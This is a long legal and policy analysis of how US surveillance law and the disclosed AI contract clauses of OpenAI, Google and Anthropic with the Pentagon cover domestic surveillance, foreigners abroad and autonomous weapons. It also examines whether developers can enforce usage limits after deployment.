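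The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 is more durable because only Congress can change it. It forbids using the armed forces to enforce domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it, and it doesn't distinguish between citizens and foreigners. A Pentagon unit therefore couldn't use a model to run a criminal investigation of the student in Boston. But the act covers policing and does little to restrict intelligence analysis. Another statute also lets the military give police the information it comes across in normal operations.

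The four people introduced at the start of the report therefore stand in very different positions:

| Person | Fourth Amendment | To intercept the person's messages for intelligence | To buy records about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen living in Berlin | Applies, usually without a warrant requirement | Attorney general's approval, at least for new surveillance carried out abroad | No court order; some agency rules |
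| German with a green card in Chicago | Applies | Individual court order | No court order; some agency rules |
| German student on a visa in Boston | Almost certainly applies | Individual court order | No court order; fewer agency rules |
| German citizen living in Berlin | Does not apply | No individual court order until March 2027 | No court order; fewest rules |

### Records the government buys

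The last column was central to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Weather apps, games and dating apps collect their users' locations, and brokers buy the data, combine it and resell it. In *Surveillance for Sale*, Resch describes Locate X, a product that lets users draw a boundary around any place on a map, see which phones were there, and trace where those phones went before and afterwards. US Special Operations Command bought access for missions overseas, and a unit of the Iowa Air National Guard bought a one-year subscription for about $35,000.

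The legal argument for these purchases goes back to the third-party doctrine of the 1970s, when the Supreme Court held that people can't expect privacy in what they hand over to a bank or a phone company. The court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where prosecutors had obtained 127 days of a suspect's location records from his phone companies. The justices ruled that obtaining the records was a search and generally required a warrant.

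On June 29, 2026, the court extended the exception in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a credit union robbery had used a warrant to make Google identify phones nearby at the time. The justices held, by six votes to three, that obtaining the suspect's location data was a search, even though the data covered only about two hours. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

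In both cases, however, the government had compelled a company to hand over the data. According to Resch, no court appears to have directly decided whether the government also needs a warrant when it buys such data. The government can argue that it is only buying what brokers offer to any customer. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has another argument, that the data it buys is different because it identifies each phone by an advertising number instead of a name or phone number.

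ICE's argument is weak because location data can identify people without their names. A phone that is at one address every night and one office every weekday points to its owner, and a 2013 study found that four points in time and space were enough to single out 95 percent of people in a dataset of 1.5 million. The open-market argument is better, but *Chatrie* has weakened it. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) argues that it makes little sense for a person's privacy to depend on whether the government paid. If users haven't really chosen to share their location with Google, it is even harder to say that they chose to share it with a broker they have never heard of.

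It is uncertain how much further *Chatrie* reaches. *New Draft Article* (2026), a law professor's summary on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, sets out three ways to read it: as a rule about location, about cell phones, or about private records held by any company. The narrowest reading would cover only one kind of purchased record that worried Amodei, records of people's movements. Browsing records from a laptop might be covered only under the widest. *Chatrie* was also a criminal case. The Supreme Court has required warrants for wiretaps aimed at domestic threats since 1972, but it has never decided whether wiretaps for foreign intelligence need them too.

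### Americans' messages in foreign intelligence files

Incidental collection creates another gap. If the person in Berlin becomes a Section 702 target and emails the engineer in Chicago, the agencies also collect the engineer's side of the conversation. They may keep it under certain rules, and the FBI can later search for it by the engineer's name without a warrant.

Congress tightened the rules for FBI searches of Section 702 data in 2024. Agents now have to justify each search for a U.S. person in writing and get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer, and with few exceptions they can't run a search solely to find evidence of a crime. The number of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

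These counts may be too low. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts narrow a larger set of results to one American's messages without the required approvals and records, as IBTimes UK reported in *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The court ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters but authorized another year of collection. The Justice Department appealed, and the ruling was still secret in late October. The government says the FBI complies with the rules in about 99 percent of searches. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that agencies could leave the filtered searches out of the audits and the annual count.

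In a decision made public in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn ruled in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching Section 702 data for a man's communications without a warrant. The man, like the engineer, was a lawful permanent resident. The judge still let prosecutors use the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith, and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

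According to Laperruque, the government has long maintained that only the original collection of data counts as surveillance, not later searches of it. This position also matters for data the government buys. Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculates that if one percent of them were American, the military obtained location data on nearly a million Americans without setting out to watch any of them.

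### What AI changes

Most of these rules apply when an agency obtains information. The law places far fewer limits on how an agency reads information it already holds, partly because agencies have always collected more than their analysts could read. An analyst who spent one minute on each of a million people in a location database would need about eight years of full-time work.

A model removes most of the practical limits on what an agency can learn from the data it holds. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, written anonymously in consultation with an expert in national security law, gives the example of a dissident whose friends never mention them by name. A keyword search would miss those messages, but a model can work out from the context whom they are about. It can also join records from separate sources. Resch recounts an allegation by US regulators that a group used purchased location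 data to track Catholic priests, one of whom had to resign. Tracking one priest this way takes a motivated person some effort, but an agency with a capable model could track everyone in the database.

*All Lawful Use* probably goes too far in suggesting that the government could lawfully have a model give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. The Privacy Act restricts the records that agencies may keep on how citizens and permanent residents use their right to free speech, and punishing people for their opinions would violate the First Amendment. However, the Privacy Act has an exception for authorized law enforcement and doesn't cover the student in Boston. A score would also be hard to challenge if the people it affected didn't know about it.

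AI also complicates the rules for incidental collection. Agencies must record each search term they use to look for a U.S. person. But an analyst could ask a model to summarize everything a German target discussed last year, and the summary might describe several Americans even though the analyst never typed their names. It isn't clear that this would count as a search for any of them. The court's objection to the filters suggests that it might, at least once the analyst asks about a particular American.

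The majority in *Chatrie* was troubled that police could reconstruct anyone's past movements with almost no effort, and an AI model makes this even easier. But that reasoning was about police obtaining the data. The Supreme Court has never ruled that an agency conducts a new search when it combines records it already lawfully holds.

### Is mass domestic surveillance already illegal?

By OpenAI's account, the Pentagon thinks it is, while Amodei thinks the law has not caught up with AI.

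The Pentagon is right about wiretapping, because FISA doesn't let it intercept Americans' calls and emails in bulk inside the United States. The Posse Comitatus Act also keeps soldiers out of most police work, and after *Chatrie* the government would struggle to defend forcing a phone company to hand over records of everyone's movements. A usage limit that banned only these activities would add little to existing law, though it might still help if the government misread that law. For about a decade, until Congress ended the programme in 2015, the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a reading of FISA that the surveillance court accepted in secret.

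Amodei is right about purchased data. No statute clearly requires a warrant for it, no court has ruled on it, and the government has never published its full legal reasoning. He is also largely right about analysis, because the main limits on what an agency does with data it already has are internal procedures. The Pentagon may have enough policy on AI and autonomous weapons to avoid a regulatory vacuum, as the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Axios, but it can rewrite that policy.

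The law has partly kept up with incidental collection. Congress has set rules for searching Americans' messages, but they don't require a warrant. The dispute over the filters also suggests that agencies had trouble applying the rules to software much simpler than a frontier model.

Laperruque thinks that by insisting on any lawful use, the Pentagon implied that some mass domestic surveillance was legal, because a ban would have changed nothing if all of it were already illegal. This isn't conclusive, since Michael objected on principle to any company setting rules for the military. The phrase that Amodei said the Pentagon wanted deleted is stronger evidence, because it concerned the analysis of bulk data, the activity the law restricts least.

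US law mostly doesn't protect foreigners abroad from mass surveillance, and neither side claimed that it does. The exceptions are the ban on bulk collection under Section 702 and the safeguards in Biden's order.

### What would settle it

A Supreme Court ruling that the government needs a warrant to buy location data would settle much of the dispute over Americans, but it probably won't come soon. *Chatrie* is back before a federal appeals court, where the defence has asked the judges to find the geofence warrant unconstitutional (Quinlan, 2026, *4th Circ. Told Geofence Warrant Doesn't Meet New Standards*), but that case doesn't involve purchased data. To challenge a purchase, someone would first have to find out that an agency had bought their data, and the published terms for Locate X forbid customers from citing the data in court. *Chatrie* took seven years from the warrant to the Supreme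 Court's ruling, even though the defendant knew about the search.

Laperruque and Ringrose think a statute would be faster than a court ruling. It could also cover web browsing and other records that a ruling on location might leave out, and it could regulate the analysis of data as well as its purchase. More than two dozen civil-liberties groups asked Congress in November to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages and to ban purchases of Americans' data. They warned that AI has made it "cheaper and easier than ever" to compile such data, in a letter quoted in Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*

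The government could clear up part of the question by publishing its legal opinions on purchased data. Companies that agree to any lawful use would then at least know what they were agreeing to. ICE has released a two-page memo on its purchases, but it is heavily redacted.

None of these steps would do much to protect the person in Berlin. Under *Verdugo-Urquidez*, a Fourth Amendment ruling on purchases would not apply to a foreigner abroad. Congress could protect foreigners abroad by statute, but even the civil-liberties groups have asked it to protect only Americans.

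## What the disclosed contract clauses cover and leave out

US law restricts the government least when it buys personal data or analyses data it already holds, so a contract clause could add the most protection there. Outsiders have to judge the clauses from extracts. OpenAI published a few paragraphs of its contract. The Information, a technology news site, reported Google's terms. TradingPedia, a website for traders, relayed the main sentences and noted that Reuters could not verify them. Anthropic never signed new terms, but emails, sworn statements and a leaked memo show parts of what each side proposed.

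| Text | Surveillance | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 28, 2026 | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | The model will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law or policy "requires human control" |
| OpenAI, March 2, 2026 | The model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals"; no "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including with bought data | No new wording published |
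| Google, April 2026, as reported | The model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance | Nor for "autonomous weapons (including target selection)" without "appropriate human oversight and control" |
| Anthropic's request | No mass surveillance of Americans, including "analysis of bulk acquired data" | No fully autonomous weapons, with room for missile defence |
| The Pentagon's offers to Anthropic | Late in the talks, Anthropic's terms without the phrase on bulk data | In an earlier draft, human oversight and the ability to override the model "as appropriate" |

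OpenAI's contract clauses don't match its red lines. The surveillance red line concerns mass surveillance, but the March 2 clause omits the word "mass", so it could protect a single American whom an analyst decides to follow. The contract is narrower than the red lines on weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The red line on weapons rules out directing autonomous weapons at all, while the clause applies only where some other rule already requires human control. Similarly, the contract covers only those high-stakes decisions that already need a person's approval.

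### What Anthropic asked for and what the Pentagon offered

In January 2026, Emil Michael emailed Dario Amodei that Anthropic's guardrails were "just not workable", according to The Next Web (2026). He also rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. Amodei objected to an "all lawful uses" standard because US law permits some domestic surveillance, and he thought the Pentagon's draft would remove his red lines completely.

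The Pentagon sent new wording in February, which Anthropic said "made virtually no progress" on either limit, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Michael, quoted by thezvi, said the Pentagon wanted to promise human oversight and the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers considered those two words a loophole. A commander who feared that an enemy might hijack the override could, without breaking the promise, decide that having no override was appropriate.

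On February 27 the Pentagon agreed to drop the words. But Michael still wanted permission to process unclassified commercial data on Americans, including their locations and browsing histories, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*. Weapons were probably not the obstacle by then. According to Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, an Anthropic spokesman said every version of the company's proposed wording allowed missile defence.

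Three days later the Pentagon accepted a clause from OpenAI that mentions commercially acquired data. On March 4, Michael wrote to Anthropic that "we are very close here" on language, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), although he announced the next day that there was no active negotiation. The wording alone therefore probably doesn't explain why OpenAI got a deal and Anthropic didn't, but several qualifiers in OpenAI's clause may have made it easier for the Pentagon to accept.

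### Whom the surveillance clauses cover

OpenAI's phrase "U.S. persons and nationals" adds very few people to the usual legal category of U.S. persons, mainly those born in American Samoa, who are US nationals but not automatically citizens. If "and" is read very literally, the phrase might cover only people who are both U.S. persons and nationals, which would exclude green card holders. That reading is unlikely to succeed because the amendment's next sentence uses "or".

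The extracts don't define "U.S. persons". The clause cites both FISA, whose definition leaves out a student on a visa, and the Fourth Amendment, which almost certainly protects that student. The student's lawyer could argue that the term covers everyone the Fourth Amendment protects. The Pentagon would have the better argument for FISA's narrower definition, because the term comes from FISA and doesn't appear in the Fourth Amendment.

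"Domestic" is harder to interpret. It could refer to where the person is, where the analyst is, or whether the person belongs to the home population. These meanings give different results for a green card holder living in Paris. The sentence on "deliberate tracking" omits "domestic", which might suggest that it covers U.S. persons anywhere. But that sentence only explains "this limitation", meaning the ban on domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon could argue that it therefore can't cover more than the ban does.

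Google's clause refers to domestic mass surveillance without mentioning legal status. On its face, it covers everyone in the United States, so the student in Boston has a better claim under Google's wording than under OpenAI's, even though critics consider Google's terms weaker.

Some other clauses in OpenAI's contract apply regardless of nationality. When the Pentagon handles anyone's private information for intelligence, it must follow directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose". That could cover a German in Berlin, but the requirement is easy to meet because foreign intelligence is such a broad category. The ban on domestic law enforcement could help the student, but it exempts whatever the law already allows.

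### What counts as surveillance

The words "unconstrained" and "private" weakened OpenAI's original clause. EFF, a US digital-rights group, asked what "unconstrained" means and who decides. A programme with almost any internal rule, such as a limit on who may log in, is constrained to some extent. The word "private" would have left location, browsing and financial records bought from data brokers available, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*.

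The March 2 amendment closed much of that gap by covering the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought this went beyond current law, provided the Pentagon applied it in good faith. Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, a competitor of the company that signed the contract.

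Carson then imagined how a hostile Pentagon lawyer might get around the clause, in comments that thezvi reproduced:

- The lawyer could give "surveillance" its technical meaning in FISA, which centres on intercepting communications. Analysing bought records would then not be surveillance at all.
- "Tracking" and "monitoring" could require watching someone over time. A single question about who went to a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York would be neither.
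- The amendment reads "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit", where a firmer contract would simply have prohibited the conduct.

The argument about FISA is the weakest of these. If using purchased data could never count as surveillance, tracking or monitoring, the amendment's reference to purchased data would have no effect, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a contract pointless. The argument about single questions is much stronger, because a model can answer thousands of separate questions about different people without following any of them over time.

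Laperruque worried about uses that fall in between, such as the military profiling people who had visited certain websites or running threat assessments before deploying troops to a US city. He suggested that the Pentagon might accept that working out where someone has been counts as tracking, but deny that giving that person a score does.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a different gap, because the Pentagon could call its surveillance of Americans incidental. A similar qualifier misled the public in March 2013, when James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden soon showed that it did so routinely, as The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* recounts.

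These words make little difference when an analyst searches for an American by name, because that is plainly deliberate. They matter when an analyst asks for everyone who was near a building in Karachi and the results include Americans. Because of these words, the clauses also don't cover honest mistakes, including the accidental over-collection that had worried Anthropic.

The amendment's opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", may be the most serious problem. They could mean that the Pentagon must obey the law and also refrain from domestic surveillance, or that it must refrain only from surveillance that the law forbids. In the second case, the clause would add nothing to an "any lawful use" standard. The reference to bought data supports the first, stronger reading, because the law mostly allows buying such data.

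Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor, told The Intercept that OpenAI might understand its contract differently from the Pentagon. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told a questioner on X that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercially available data at scale. The Intercept called this false and cited a declassified 2022 report in which the government described collecting such data. If Mulligan thought the law already banned the practice, she had less reason to insist on contract wording that clearly banned it.

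### Google's "should not" and its lack of a veto

Under the disclosed terms, Google's model "is not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance. In contracts, "shall not" normally creates a duty, whereas "should not" may only express an expectation. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus against such uses.

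The sentence is also ambiguous, because the phrase "without appropriate human oversight and control" comes after both surveillance and weapons. If it applies to both, the Pentagon could conduct mass domestic surveillance as long as a person supervised it. If it applies only to weapons, Google's terms advise against such surveillance altogether. The spokesperson's statement had the same word order, so it didn't resolve the ambiguity.

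Google's contract also gives the company no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Anthropic offered nearly the same wording, though critics have treated Google's clause as a major concession. According to *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, Sarah Heck of Anthropic stated under oath that the company had proposed a statement that its licence gave it no right to control or veto lawful military decisions.

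A supplier can give up a veto over individual operations and still keep a firm prohibition, which would let it complain if the Pentagon broke the contract. Anthropic wanted that combination. Google's sentence giving up a veto matters more because the limits beside it are so weak. Most of the surveillance that worried Amodei is lawful, so the Pentagon could call it a lawful operational decision and point out that Google had no right to stop it.

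### Whether OpenAI's contract freezes the law

Almost all the legal opinions seen by thezvi rejected OpenAI's claim that its contract holds the Pentagon to the rules "as they exist today".

The contract cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023, which is the best evidence for OpenAI. But the date appears only in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date, so a new policy could narrow what that sentence covers.

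The references to surveillance law help OpenAI even less. The ones that name acts include years, as in "FISA Act of 1978", but the years only identify the acts. Nobody seems to think that the FISA reference excludes Section 702, which Congress added in 2008. The references to the executive order and the Pentagon directives on intelligence have no dates.

If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon would have to follow both current law and the standards in force in February 2026. For example, if a new weapons directive relaxed the testing rules, the Pentagon would still have to test weapons that use OpenAI's models to the 2023 standard. The published wording supports OpenAI's reading for testing but not for human control or surveillance. An unpublished clause might hold those rules at their February 2026 versions too.

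### The exclusion of the National Security Agency

OpenAI wrote on March 2 that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. Any service to them "would require a new agreement". Altman wrote on X that it would require a "follow-on modification" to the existing contract, which sounds like a smaller step.

This exclusion could protect more people than any of OpenAI's surveillance clauses, because it restricts which agencies can use the model rather than whom they can watch with it. If the NSA can't use the model, it can't use it to watch a German in Berlin.

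However, OpenAI hasn't published contract language for the exclusion. Carson told The Intercept that he didn't believe the provision was in the contract, because it would prevent the model from being used for urgent intelligence analysis for the war with Iran. Rozenshtein thought such a restriction belonged in the contract, not in a social media post. The Pentagon may have made a separate promise, which might be harder to rely on in a dispute.

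Even a binding exclusion of intelligence agencies would leave gaps. Laperruque asked whether intelligence staff on a joint task force could use the model, and whether an excluded agency could ask another part of the Pentagon to run a task for it. Much of the data buying also happens outside those agencies. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app, and the exclusion would probably not apply to it because it is a military command rather than an intelligence agency.

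The exclusion may also be temporary. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place". The March announcement can't show whether OpenAI has since reached an agreement with the agency, and such an agreement could be secret.

### Weapons clauses and Directive 3000.09

The weapons clauses protect foreigners abroad and U.S. citizens at home equally. How much they protect either group depends largely on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons.

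The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public version of the directive, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A drone that patrols an area and picks which vehicles to hit is autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that steers itself to a ship a sailor has chosen, engages only targets that an operator has selected.

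The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must test them in realistic conditions, and operators must have clear procedures for switching them on and off. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some defensive systems, such as a supervised gun that protects a ship from incoming missiles, don't need this review.

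The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon, Michael Horowitz told reporters when the Pentagon released it (Breaking Defense, 2023). That weakens OpenAI's clause, which applies only where a rule "requires human control". The directive's central requirement is human *judgment*, which a commander's decision to launch an autonomous drone can satisfy. The Pentagon could then argue that OpenAI's clause didn't apply because no rule required human control after the launch. OpenAI also relies on a technical barrier outside the clause, which is that it runs its models only in the cloud.

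The directive also leaves out systems that aren't weapons. These could include a language model that reads intelligence reports and recommends targets to an officer, even if the officer approves every recommendation within seconds. Google's wording is better here because it includes "target selection", but it would still allow this use with "appropriate" oversight. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system itself.

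Trump's June order to update the directive also requires annual reviews. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned a week after the order that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He also feared that an enemy might try to get an ally to close its bases to US forces by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident.

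The 90-day deadline passed on September 3. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have issued one internally. It had already changed its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says the doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that future wars may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own.

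The April doctrine doesn't show what the new directive will require, but it makes the undated reference to the directive in OpenAI's contract more important. If the Pentagon removes a requirement for human control, the clause that depends on it could restrict less without anyone amending the contract. The wording of Google's "appropriate human oversight" clause doesn't tie it to the directive, but the Pentagon would probably use its own policy to decide what is appropriate.

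### Four people in one location database

Suppose a military command that isn't an intelligence agency buys location records for two million phones and uses a model to work out where each owner lives, works and worships. The command intends to profile everyone in the database, including a US citizen in Ohio, a US permanent resident staying in Paris, a German student on a visa in Boston, and a German citizen in Berlin.

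| Clause | Citizen in Ohio | Permanent resident in Paris | Student on a visa in Boston | German in Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 28: "unconstrained monitoring" | Text does not decide | Text does not decide | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| OpenAI, March 2: "domestic surveillance" | Probably forbidden | Text does not decide | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| OpenAI, March 2: "deliberate tracking" | Forbidden on a plain reading | Text does not decide | Probably not covered | Not covered |
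| Google: domestic mass surveillance | Text does not decide | Text does not decide | Text does not decide | Not covered |
| Anthropic's request, never agreed | Forbidden | Text does not decide | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The citizen in Ohio gained the most from OpenAI's amendment. Under the February text, the Pentagon could have argued that bought records weren't private, or that its internal rules meant the monitoring wasn't unconstrained. After March 2, it would have to argue that compiling months of people's movements by name and address isn't tracking, which would be difficult because the amendment specifically mentions bought data.

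Whether the limits protect the permanent resident in Paris depends on the meaning of "domestic" in OpenAI's and Google's clauses and of "Americans" in Anthropic's request. The resident is still a U.S. person, but the surveillance concerns movements in France. If the database also shows the resident's earlier movements in Chicago, the Pentagon would have a harder time arguing that the profile isn't domestic.

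The student in Boston and the citizen in Ohio are both in the United States, so Google's clause applies to them equally. A programme covering two million phones is surely mass surveillance. But the clause may not protect either of them, because "should not" may not be binding and human supervision may be enough to allow the programme.

The Ohio citizen would have less protection if the command had a different purpose. If it said it was looking for foreign arms smugglers and had the model profile everyone only to find them, it could call the citizen's profile incidental, and OpenAI's amendment wouldn't clearly forbid that. If an analyst later opened the profile to see where the citizen had been, the surveillance would become deliberate, at least on an ordinary reading.

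No surveillance clause in the table covers the German in Berlin. OpenAI's requirement of a defined foreign intelligence purpose might apply, but only if the work is an intelligence activity and bought location data count as private information. The German would have the same protection as the others only if the command connected the profiles to a weapon, because the weapons clauses don't depend on nationality.

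### Changes that critics propose

Rozenshtein thinks OpenAI can't clear up the doubts without releasing the contract. Publication would show whether the contract defines "surveillance", contains the NSA exclusion, ties the limits to the law as it stood at signing, or lets another clause override them. Definitions of ordinary words shouldn't have to stay secret, even if some operational details do.

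Carson's objection to "the Department understands" suggests replacing that phrase with a direct prohibition. The Pentagon could then no longer argue that the sentence only records its opinion. The contract could also put the duty to obey the law in a separate sentence, so that nobody could read "consistent with applicable laws" as an exception to the ban on domestic surveillance.

Laperruque wants OpenAI to clarify whether its limits cover searching, sorting and analysing data as well as collecting it. A definition that included all of these would cover the single question about the mosque in Tulsa. It would also give Americans much of what Anthropic sought with its phrase on bulk data, without anyone having to define "mass" surveillance.

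He also wants clarity about large datasets that will inevitably include Americans. The strictest solution would replace "intentionally" with a ban on any surveillance of Americans that the Pentagon could foresee. That would cover the prayer app, but it could also stop the military from analysing almost any large foreign dataset. A more workable clause might let the Pentagon analyse the foreign data but require it to remove Americans' records where it can, and forbid it to search the remaining data for Americans.

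Laperruque's questions suggest writing the NSA exclusion so that it covers joint task forces and work done at an intelligence agency's request. OpenAI could also promise to announce any new agreement with such an agency. The company could still change its policy, but the public would know if it did.

Axios reported that the group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" that would give a person at least a few seconds to consider an attack proposed by an AI system. A contract could include the same rule. It would set a measurable minimum for "appropriate" oversight, but that minimum is probably too low. Laperruque noted that Israeli personnel using Lavender, an AI targeting system, spent less than a minute on each target and described themselves as a stamp of approval. CSIS's proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon would add testing and review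 before anyone used the system, which might help more than giving a person a few extra seconds to consider each attack.

Most of these changes would improve protection for Americans but not for the German in Berlin. To cover that person, a drafter would have to remove "domestic" and "U.S. persons and nationals" from the surveillance clause. The Pentagon would be very unlikely to accept a ban on all surveillance, so the new clause would need to say which foreign surveillance it allowed. The German Constitutional Court's conditions for bulk surveillance could provide a model.

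## Whether usage limits can be enforced after deployment

Suppose an analyst at a Pentagon command uses OpenAI's model to profile the German engineer in Chicago, and everyone agrees that the contract forbids it. OpenAI would first have to find out, and would then need either a contractual remedy or a technical way to stop the analyst. The engineer, who has the most at stake, isn't a party to the contract.

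### What a developer can do about a breach

The developer's options depend on how the government bought the model. Procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman describes the main purchasing routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* The most common is a commercial purchase, in which an agency buys a model much as it would buy office software. Procurement rules limit the government to terms customary in the market, so the supplier's standard terms, including its usage policy, are the starting point. If an agency adds Google's Gemini to an existing software agreement, that agreement's terms usually apply to the model too.

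A supplier can fairly easily get a usage limit into a commercial contract, but it has much more difficulty doing anything when the government breaks one. Tillipman explains that under an ordinary procurement contract, a supplier typically has to keep performing while it pursues its claim, and the remedy is usually money. The supplier could spend months or years serving the analyst whose conduct it was complaining about. Even a successful claim might not be worth much, because damages compensate a supplier for its own losses, and the supplier would lose little except some reputation if the engineer were profiled.

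The Pentagon used Other Transaction agreements, which fall outside the ordinary procurement rules, for its 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The usual disputes statute doesn't apply to these agreements, so a supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. A company with enough leverage could negotiate stronger remedies than it would have under an ordinary contract, such as the right to suspend access as soon as it finds a violation, but a company in a hurry to sign could end up with very little protection.

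In March, Tillipman couldn't tell which form OpenAI's February 27 classified deal took, because the company called it an agreement, a contract and a deal interchangeably. Contract records that The Intercept obtained include it as an amendment to the 2025 prototype agreement, so it is probably an Other Transaction agreement too. OpenAI's remedies for a breach therefore depend on terms that the public hasn't seen.

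When an integrator supplies the model, there is another contract between the developer and the user. If an officer using Claude through Palantir broke Anthropic's usage policy, Anthropic's clearest claim would probably be against Palantir, which had accepted the policy. Palantir would then have to decide whether to confront the Pentagon.

OpenAI wrote that it could terminate its contract if the Pentagon violated the terms. It hasn't disclosed how much notice it would have to give, or whether the Pentagon could fix the violation first. Termination also comes too late for anyone the violation has already harmed.

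In wartime, the government might not let a supplier leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth had already warned Anthropic at a February 24 meeting that he might use one such power, the Defense Production Act, to compel the company to provide Claude without its restrictions.

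### Why the people a limit protects can't sue on it

A contract normally gives rights only to the parties that sign it. US courts make an exception for outsiders whom a contract was meant to benefit directly, but they apply it narrowly to government contracts. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), a county that ran public clinics sued drug companies for charging more than their pricing agreements with the federal government allowed. The Supreme Court rejected the suit, although the agreements existed to give such clinics lower prices. Congress hadn't let clinics sue under the statute behind the agreements, and the Court wouldn't let them bring essentially the same claim under the agreements themselves.

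The engineer in Chicago would face a similar objection, because OpenAI's clauses rely heavily on the Constitution and existing statutes. The engineer would also be suing the government, which people can do only where Congress has allowed it.

OpenAI couldn't easily sue on the engineer's behalf either because, as Tillipman notes, a company generally can't assert other people's Fourth Amendment rights. But if its contract requires the Pentagon to comply with the amendment, the company can treat a violation as a breach of contract. A clause that only repeats the law can therefore give one more party a reason to object.

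The engineer could also sue under the Fourth Amendment or a surveillance statute, but would need evidence of having been watched. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups could not challenge Section 702 because they couldn't show that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to.

Like the engineer, the person in Berlin has no right to sue under the contract, but the person in Berlin also has no Fourth Amendment claim. If a company extended its limits to foreigners abroad, those foreigners would depend on the company to enforce the limits even more than Americans do. A contract could in principle give the people it protects a right to sue, but the Pentagon would be very unlikely to sign it.

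### What developers can see on a classified network

The California court called Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit" because the company can't read the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the policy by technical means. Once Claude is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. To change how it behaves, the company has to train a new model and the Pentagon has to accept it. In April, Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

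Anthropic had a reason to stress how little control it has, since it was fighting a claim that it might sabotage military systems. But according to S&P Global, the government's lawyers conceded at a hearing in March that they had no evidence Anthropic could update a model on Pentagon systems without consent, although they said an audit was under way.

On February 28, a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The Pentagon used a platform that runs Claude to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that when Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei about the school, he said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said.

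Amodei nevertheless said that the use hadn't violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. He may know what the Pentagon's procedures require, but he can't tell from Anthropic's systems whether an officer followed them that day. Claude may have had nothing to do with the mistake. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* recounts CNN's conclusion that the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated classification of the school as a military target was at least partly to blame. But if Claude had been at fault, Anthropic would have had to learn that from someone else.

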